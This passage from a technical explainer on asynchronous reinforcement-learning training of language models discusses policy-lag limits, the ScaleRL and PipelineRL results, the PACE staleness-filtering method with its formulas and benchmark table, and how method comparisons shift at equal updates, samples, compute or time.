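The constants from the Llama experiments do not carry over to other systems. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) presents a training recipe, ScaleRL, with a maximum lag of 8 updates and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. The product is 4 × 10⁻⁶, for which the Llama formula would predict a collapse after 64 updates, but an 8-billion-parameter model trained stably for 7,400 updates. ScaleRL uses a different loss, CISPO, and other changes that stabilize training. The relation between lag and learning rate may still hold there, but anyone using the recipe would have to measure the limit again.

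The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare design choices. For each one, the team fitted a curve to the model's success rate R after C GPU-hours:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting success rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute needed for half of the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

They compared two ways of generating rollouts, each with k set to 1 and 8. The first worked in rounds, with k updates per round. The second was a version of PipelineRL in which the trainer pauses if it gets k updates ahead of the sampler. The PipelineRL version approached its performance ceiling with much less compute, which they attribute to less idle time and fresher data.

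The paper is inconsistent about whether the pipeline also raises the ceiling. The main text describes the ceilings as similar, but an appendix says the choice affects them. When the team replaced the pipeline in the finished recipe with rounds of eight updates, the ceiling stayed within the 0.02 margin of error, which supports the main text. Within the pipeline, limits of 4 and 8 worked equally well.

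Reducing the numerical mismatch between sampling and training made a larger difference in the early experiments. Computing the model's last layer in 32-bit precision, in both the sampling and training software, raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. This change made little difference for the same model in the finished recipe.

Tülu 3, an open model, used a lag of one update, according to Noukhovitch and colleagues. Khatri and colleagues report that Qwen3 used rounds of several updates and Magistral used a pipeline, but don't give either model's lag. Pardinas and colleagues trained Apriel-Reasoner with PipelineRL, using half of the 64 processors to generate responses. Their list of training settings doesn't include a limit on lag. The known limits range from 1 update for Tülu 3 to 8 for ScaleRL and for AReaL in mathematics, far below the lags of hundreds of updates in some experiments.

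### Rollouts that age while they wait

A rollout can become stale while the model is writing it or while it waits for the trainer. Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, measure the two separately. If version vₜ wrote token t, the response was finished at version c, and the trainer uses it at version j, then its average lag over T tokens is

(1/T) Σ (j − vₜ) = (1/T) Σ (c − vₜ) + (j − c)

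The first term on the right is *generation staleness* and the second is *waiting staleness*. Suppose version 10 generated the first half of a response, version 12 generated the rest, and the trainer used it at version 17. Then generation staleness is 1, waiting staleness is 5, and the average lag is 6.

Waiting staleness grows when the samplers produce responses faster than the trainer uses them. If 96 groups of responses are waiting and the trainer takes the oldest 12 for each update, a new group waits about eight updates. This backlog makes the data older without making training faster, because the trainer is already busy.

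Generation staleness is highest for long responses, which tend to come from difficult problems, so discarding the rollouts with the greatest lag can remove the hardest examples. In a test with a fixed policy, groups with lower accuracy tended to have greater lag. Filtering by lag alone also gave higher training rewards than synchronous training late in the run, but lower benchmark accuracy, as one would expect if the training data had become easier.

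The team's method, PACE (Pool-Aware Control of Effective Staleness), first sets the fraction of finished rollouts to discard. With N rollouts waiting and a target of N*, this rejection rate is (N − N*)/N, or zero if the pool is at or below its target. With 60 waiting and a target of 45, it is 25%. PACE smooths the rate over time so it doesn't jump with every change in the pool.

PACE then ranks the rollouts by their *effective staleness*:

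waiting staleness + F × generation staleness

The weight F, between 0 and 1, depends on how much the model has changed its view of the text already written. When new weights arrive in the middle of a response, the system recomputes the probabilities of the existing tokens and averages the absolute changes in their logarithms. It finds the percentile q of this average among recent responses and sets

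F = q⁴ / (q⁴ + (1 − q)⁴)

Suppose a long response has a generation staleness of 5 and a waiting staleness of 1. If its probabilities changed less than those of 80% of recent responses, q is 0.2, F is about 0.004, and the effective staleness is 1.02. A short response generated by a single version that then waited six updates has an effective staleness of 6. Both have an average lag of 6, but PACE would discard the short one first. At a rejection rate of 25%, PACE rejects any rollout whose effective staleness would be in the top quarter of recent scores.

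The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, at each run's best checkpoint within 300 updates. The models in the last column could run code over several turns.

| Method | Single response, Qwen3 8B | Several turns with code, Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 41.1% | 45.1% |
| Asynchronous, no filter | 36.3% | 29.2% |
| M2PO | 38.8% | 39.1% |
| PACE, weighted generation staleness only | 36.2% | 44.2% |
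| PACE, unweighted lag | 39.2% | 45.8% |
| PACE | 41.3% | 47.9% |

PACE matched synchronous training on single-response tasks and outperformed it on multi-turn tasks. Ranking rollouts by generation staleness alone brought no gain on single-response tasks, even though it used the same rule for how many to discard, so it also matters which rollouts a filter removes.

The multi-turn comparison is less controlled. PACE had four processors for generation, while the unfiltered system had two. The synchronous baseline made four updates from each batch, so some of its samples were also slightly stale.

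### Equal updates, samples, compute or time

PACE's filter adds little time to each update. On six processors, an average update took 28.2 seconds with PACE, 26.2 seconds without a filter and 97.0 seconds with synchronous training. Which method performs best can therefore depend on whether they are compared after the same number of updates or the same amount of time.

Suppose a synchronous run reaches a certain accuracy after 100 updates, and an unfiltered asynchronous run needs 200 because its samples are stale. Each update uses 144 responses, as in the single-response experiments. With the measured times, the totals are:

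| Needed to reach the same accuracy | Synchronous | Asynchronous | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates | 100 | 200 | synchronous |
| Responses used | 14,400 | 28,800 | synchronous |
| Processor-hours | 16.2 | 8.7 | asynchronous |
| Elapsed hours | 2.7 | 1.5 | asynchronous |

The asynchronous run learns less than the synchronous run from the same number of updates, but more from the same amount of compute. On the same six processors, 200 asynchronous updates at 26.2 seconds each take 5,240 seconds, while 100 synchronous updates at 97.0 seconds each take 9,700 seconds. The two runs would break even if the asynchronous run needed about 3.7 times as many updates.

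Compute here means processor-hours, which include idle time. The asynchronous run uses fewer processor-hours because it keeps the processors busy, but it performs about twice as many arithmetic operations as the synchronous run, so it is again less efficient by that measure. A system can also finish sooner but use more processor-hours. For example, one that takes half the time on three times as many processors uses 50% more.

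Counting generated responses favours methods that reuse them. If the asynchronous run used every response twice, it would need to generate only 14,400 and would tie on that measure. Counting only the responses used in training favours PACE, which discards some finished responses, because the count leaves out the compute spent generating them.

The choice of synchronous baseline also matters, because some of the speedup from asynchronous training is possible without stale samples. *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) describes a system that starts training on finished responses while the sampler is still writing others, but keeps all the data strictly on-policy. Training on stale samples would save less idle time compared with such a baseline.

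Which setting does better at equal compute can depend on the compute budget. Khatri and colleagues found that small batches led early in training but larger ones overtook them as compute grew. A short comparison can end before such a reversal, or before a collapse that a low learning rate has only delayed.
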